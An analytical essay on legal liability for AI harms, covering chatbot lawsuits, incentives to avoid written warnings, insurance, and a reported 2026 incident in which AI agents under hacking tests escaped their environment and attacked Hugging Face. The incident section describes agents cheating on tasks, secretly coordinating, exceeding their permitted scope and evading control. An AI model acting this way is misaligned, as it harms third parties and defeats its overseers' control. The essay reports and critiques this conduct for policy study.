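OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT 21 months later. No jury has yet decided whether the model was defective. A verdict in 2027 or 2028 would come after its withdrawal from ChatGPT but could still set a standard for later models. Each delay gives companies more time to sell products before the rules are settled.

Chatbot developers may avoid verdicts by settling, as YouTube and Meta have in social media cases, which are a few years further along. Juries in New Mexico and California found companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). YouTube then reached a confidential settlement a month before the next Los Angeles trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*), and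 Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

A defendant can settle the cases it is most likely to lose and fight the rest, so the rulings may make the law look more favourable to companies than it is. Families have every right to accept these settlements, and nobody should expect a grieving parent to go through a trial to inform the public.

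The law professor Eric Goldman thinks that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits may overwhelm the AI industry (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The suits look unlikely to overwhelm the largest developers, given what 33 awards might cost. Smaller companies are more exposed, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests, though the company also had business problems.

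### The incentive not to write things down

Because an internal warning is good evidence for the families who sue, a company may prefer that nobody write one. Suppose a chatbot company expects 20 suits with average damages of $5 million. If there was no written warning, families win 30% of the suits. If the company ignored a warning, families win 70%, and each winning family also gets $20 million in punitive damages. Acting on the warning costs $50 million and reduces the number of suits to 10, of which families win 30%.

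| What happens | Cost of the fix | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes a warning | 0 | $30m | $30m |
| The company ignores a warning | 0 | $350m | $350m |
| The company acts on a warning | $50m | $15m | $65m |

Once someone has written a warning, the company saves $285 million by acting on it, which is how liability should work. But the company spends the least if nobody writes a warning, even though twice as many people are harmed as when it fixes the problem. Without ordering anyone to keep quiet, managers can tell staff to raise concerns by phone, or to copy in a lawyer so that the company can claim the message is privileged.

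In a 2024 antitrust ruling, a federal judge criticised the lengths to which Google had gone to avoid leaving written records. Its practices included automatically deleting chats and training that encouraged employees to involve lawyers in sensitive messages. The case did not concern AI safety, but the same habits would make it harder for engineers to warn one another about a dangerous model.

The law limits this behaviour to some extent. A company must preserve relevant documents once it expects a lawsuit, and a court can punish it for destroying them. Pleading ignorance is also unlikely to defeat a failure-to-warn claim if the company could have discovered the risk. Litigation doesn't always stop a company from measuring a danger or talking about it: OpenAI published the 0.15% figure while the Raines were suing it. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require written assessments of the largest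 risks, so discussing those risks only by phone isn't enough, but they don't require a record of every engineer's worry about a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

Lawsuits also uncover documents that no regulator asked for. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to request and have a strong financial reason to keep looking. Sutskever's memo became public through Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, though no AI safety law had required the company to disclose it. Families suing over a death then used it in their own complaints. In the chatbot cases, lawyers can ask for test results, launch schedules and records of what the monitoring system flagged. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish any of these in that detail.

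How much the public learns depends on whether a case goes to trial. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents under a court order that keeps them confidential, and the documents can stay confidential if the case settles. Regulators can sometimes get them later, but they first need to know what to ask for.

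## The Hugging Face break-in and liability for catastrophic harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The damage was modest, and OpenAI could easily pay for it. But nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and more capable agents might cause more harm than any developer could pay for.

### What happened in July

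OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, so it gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string of data. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By the company's own account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace its passwords and keys, and hire outside investigators,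 writes the blogger Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*

METR published the findings of its investigation on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the hidden data, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

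The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting, they weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs, though no court had ordered it to do either. (In October it dismissed two researchers who had worked on the investigation and a colleague, for reasons the three dispute.)

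### Who sued

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Three lawsuits followed.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendants | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | OpenAI | A ban on accessing computers without authorisation, including through AI agents |
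| November | Four other non-profits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business | Court orders on future conduct |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations |

LASST doesn't seek damages. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, it accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that sued an insurer. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". The other non-profits cite a wider set of incidents. Those in Platkin LLP's complaint include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia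 police.

California's suit is the most serious of the three. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

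The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 incidents would bring a total of $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately, and the total could then be much higher because OpenAI has made many statements to hundreds of millions of users. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

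Hugging Face itself hasn't sued. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed. Nothing indicates that a court had ruled on any of the three suits by early December, or that OpenAI had settled one or paid a penalty.

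### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued for negligence, it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. This might be difficult, because Hugging Face mostly lost money and staff time, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses did, because the agents tampered with its own machines. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to cover financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which would remove the doubt.

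Foreseeability looks easier to prove, even though OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", because a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI also admits that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was.

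OpenAI's best defence may be that it wasn't careless. A company that wants to know how dangerous a model is has a good reason to test it with some safeguards off. Hugging Face would reply that testing this way called for a more secure environment and closer monitoring. The two sides would also argue about how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to the state's complaint, however, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

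Following an industry's usual practice isn't a complete defence, so OpenAI couldn't rely solely on its rivals having had similar incidents. In 1932 a federal appeal court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would also help Hugging Face, since it would let a jury infer carelessness from the break-in itself.

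Causation would be much simpler than in the suits over deaths linked to chatbots. The break-in wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's test, and AB 316 stops the company from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still say that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents used flaws in its software and login credentials that its users had left exposed online. That argument would probably reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

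Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, requires intent, and that no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. In August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether carelessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

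Even if Hugging Face proved its whole case, it could recover only what it lost. If it lost $10 million, the damages would equal less than seven hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion. The damages would compensate only for the harm the agents did, so OpenAI would pay nothing for the risk that they might have reached a hospital or a power grid instead.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

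Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but this rule would apply only if a court considered OpenAI's activity abnormally dangerous. California courts weigh six factors: how likely harm is, how severe it could be, whether reasonable care would remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and how much the community gains from it.

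Under the third factor, an argument that helps either side on negligence can weaken its position on strict liability. The California Attorney General blames the break-in on a flawed test environment and poor oversight, which suggests that a careful company could have prevented it. That supports a negligence claim but makes strict liability harder to establish. In 1990 a federal appeal court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway tank car because ordinary care would have prevented it. If OpenAI argues that no AI lab knows how to prevent such incidents, it helps to show that the activity is abnormally dangerous, which supports strict liability.

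Dean Ball doesn't want courts to govern frontier development, but his paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* contains some of the best evidence for strict liability. He writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that these problems may never have a perfect solution. If he is right, some accidents will happen however careful developers are. Strict liability would make developers pay for those accidents, which would give them a reason to look for new precautions.

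The case against strict liability rests partly on AI's benefits and on how common it has become, with more than a billion users. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and fewer still have hundreds of agents practise hacking. A court could limit strict liability to that kind of test without treating every chatbot as abnormally dangerous. However, if developers are strictly liable for accidents during safety tests but not for accidents after release, they have a reason to test less, so the rule would need to cover both.

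A legislature could impose strict liability instead of a court. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro argues for applying "ultrahazardous", the older legal term for dangerous activities subject to strict liability, but accepts that this wouldn't calm fears about existential risk. His modesty is justified, because strict liability doesn't help much once the damages exceed what the company can pay.

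### When the harm is larger than the company

If a developer has $500 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion a year (0.1% of $10 trillion). But the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $500 million a year (0.1% of $500 billion). It therefore bears at most 5% of the expected harm, and the rest falls on other people.

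A precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe saves society $5 billion a year but saves the developer only $0.25 billion. A company that considers only its own costs would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on it, although society would gain five times that amount.

The example assumes that a court always holds the developer liable and collects everything it owns. In practice, a court could collect less, because much of an AI company's value is investors' expectation of future profit, which would largely vanish after a catastrophe. On the other hand, managers who think a catastrophe would kill them have a personal reason to prevent it, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts. If a smaller disaster caused $5 billion of damage, the same developer could pay for it in full, so it would bear the whole risk.

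### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, also argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm closely related to a possible catastrophe. The developer would compensate the victim and also pay for the larger risk it had taken, before any catastrophe happened. This proposal extends Shavell's reasoning about defendants who escape lawsuits to those who escape paying through bankruptcy.

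The Hugging Face break-in is close to an ideal case for this. The agents caused real but limited harm by getting out of their developer's control, which is also how some researchers expect a catastrophe to begin.

In the example, punitive damages have to cover the $9.5 billion a year that the developer doesn't expect to pay. The award needed in each case depends on how often related smaller harms occur. If there is a 1% chance of one each year, a court would have to award $950 billion ($9.5 billion divided by 1%).

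| Yearly chance of a related smaller harm | Punitive damages needed | Share of catastrophic risk the developer then bears |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $950 billion, more than its assets | 55% |
| 2% | $475 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $95 billion | 100% |
| 50% | $19 billion | 100% |

So the proposal works fully only if the yearly chance of a smaller harm is at least about 2%. Even at 1%, it does much better than ordinary liability. A court that took all $500 billion would add $5 billion to the developer's expected yearly payment, raising the developer's share of the risk from 5% to 55%.

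The table treats the chance of catastrophe as known. A jury would have to estimate it, and no one has a reliable way to do so. If the true figure were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the correct award at a 10% frequency of smaller harms would fall from $95 billion to $9.5 billion. If it were 1%, the award would rise to $950 billion. AI safety researchers disagree by more than that. Weil could answer that ordinary liability implicitly treats the uninsurable part of the risk as zero, which is surely wrong too. That is a fair argument for charging something, but it doesn't help a court choose between $9.5 billion and $950 billion.

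The proposal also depends on whether the precautions that prevent smaller harms prevent larger ones. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the yearly chance of a smaller harm from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If courts still award $95 billion when the smaller harm occurs, the developer's expected punitive payment drops from $9.5 billion to $0.95 billion a year. For the proposal to work, courts would have to identify the harms that share a cause with the catastrophe they fear. An agent escaping a test seems a much better candidate than a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

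Existing law is probably the biggest obstacle. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and Weil's proposal would require removing that condition. The US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution limits punitive damages, and said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, that guideline would allow about $90 million. An award of $95 billion would be 9,500 times its loss. The Court lets judges consider potential as well as actual harm, but it ruled in 2007 that juries can't punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone hurt by a catastrophe would be outside it. A statute might help, although the constitutional limit would still apply.

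Finally, liability constrains a developer only if somebody is willing to sue. Hugging Face, the one company with an obvious claim for damages in July, asked for computing power instead. It might have sued if $95 billion had been at stake.

### Insurance

Weil also suggests that legislatures could require developers to carry liability insurance for more than their assets would cover. A small developer with $2 billion in assets that might cause a $50 billion disaster bears only 4% of that risk. If the law made it buy $50 billion of cover, and the premium depended on how carefully it worked, it would have a reason to care about nearly all of the risk. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer until an inspector had seen its test environment.

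Insurance can't do the same for a $10 trillion loss. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had about $735 billion in capital in mid-2025. If they committed all of it to covering the developer in the example, they and the developer together could pay 12% of the damage.

Insurers have been moving away from AI risk. W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of business policy. That November the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can cope with one large claim, but are more afraid of a single faulty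 model causing thousands of claims at once.

If no insurer will sell the cover, a law that requires it amounts to a ban. The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would offer only $60 million per reactor, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In its present form, the Act works in layers:

1. Each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance.
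2. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays towards it, up to about $166 million for each reactor. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion.
3. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed.

After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

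Cristian Trout, who has a partly commercial interest in compulsory insurance, recommended a version of this for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The second layer is its most attractive feature, because every operator stands to lose money if another has an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute through which they inspect and rate one another's plants. A similar pool could give Anthropic and Google a financial reason to ask what OpenAI was doing with its hacking agents, though OpenAI would be reluctant to show its research to competitors.

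The amounts are far too small for the worst cases. If six frontier developers each promised $50 billion, their pool would cover 3% of a $10 trillion loss. The cap looks low even for nuclear power. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, more than ten times the American cap, so taxpayers or victims would bear most of the cost of a similar accident in the United States. Price-Anderson was also never meant to keep reactors safe by itself, as operators need a federal licence to run one.

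### Liability shields

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for meeting safety standards. In Ball's, the most developed of these, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by being lenient.

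This could be a good bargain. If liability makes a developer bear only 5% of the worst risks, as in the example, society gives up little by waiving it for those risks and may gain a lot from an inspector who checks the company's work. Ball's shield also wouldn't have protected OpenAI in July, because no customer misused anything.

A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, SB 3444, would have given developers much more protection while requiring much less of them. It would have shielded them from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It is unclear how far the bill got. It is separate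 from the frontier AI law that Illinois passed.

A company could meet the first condition with a framework as vague as most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored. The shield would also start at too low a level of harm. A developer with $500 billion can pay for a $5 billion disaster, so liability gives it a strong reason to prevent one, and the bill would have removed that reason unless the victims could prove recklessness. Supporters could fairly say that one clear rule is better than having juries in 50 states decide afterwards what a safe model looks like. But that is a reason to set a demanding standard before limiting liability, and the bill mainly required companies to write documents.

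### How far to rely on liability

The best case against relying on liability is that damages work only if someone is left to pay them and someone is left to receive them. After a catastrophe on the scale of the example, nobody could pay, and after human extinction, nobody would be left to receive payment either. Weil's proposed fix needs a smaller accident to come first, a plaintiff willing to sue, a jury that can estimate a probability nobody can measure, and a Supreme Court that will accept the award. An overconfident developer could also ignore the threat of damages because it doesn't expect to have an accident. Two of Shavell's four factors, the injurer's inability to pay and the chance that it never faces a suit, count against liability here almost regardless of how courts adjust the rules.

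Defenders of liability reply that no well-informed regulator with full powers exists to take its place. Congress hasn't passed a safety law, and by California's own reading, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. The state's attorney general instead sued within four months, using general laws that long predate AI agents. Legislators also don't know which precautions to require, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out. Weil presents liability as a complement to regulation, and his critics mostly agree on that point.

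The pending suits also avoid part of the problem because the plaintiffs mainly want court orders, which a company must obey even if it can't afford to pay damages in full. LASST asks the court to order OpenAI and its agents to stay out of other people's computers, and leaves the company to work out how. If a judge granted the order, another break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court even if the victim lost nothing. But the judge would usually learn of a violation only after the agents had escaped again. To prevent one, somebody would have to inspect the test environment beforehand, and courts have no staff for that. California's suit could lead to a settlement or order that funds an outside monitor, like those courts have imposed on police departments and polluters, and the monitor would then do much of a regulator's job.
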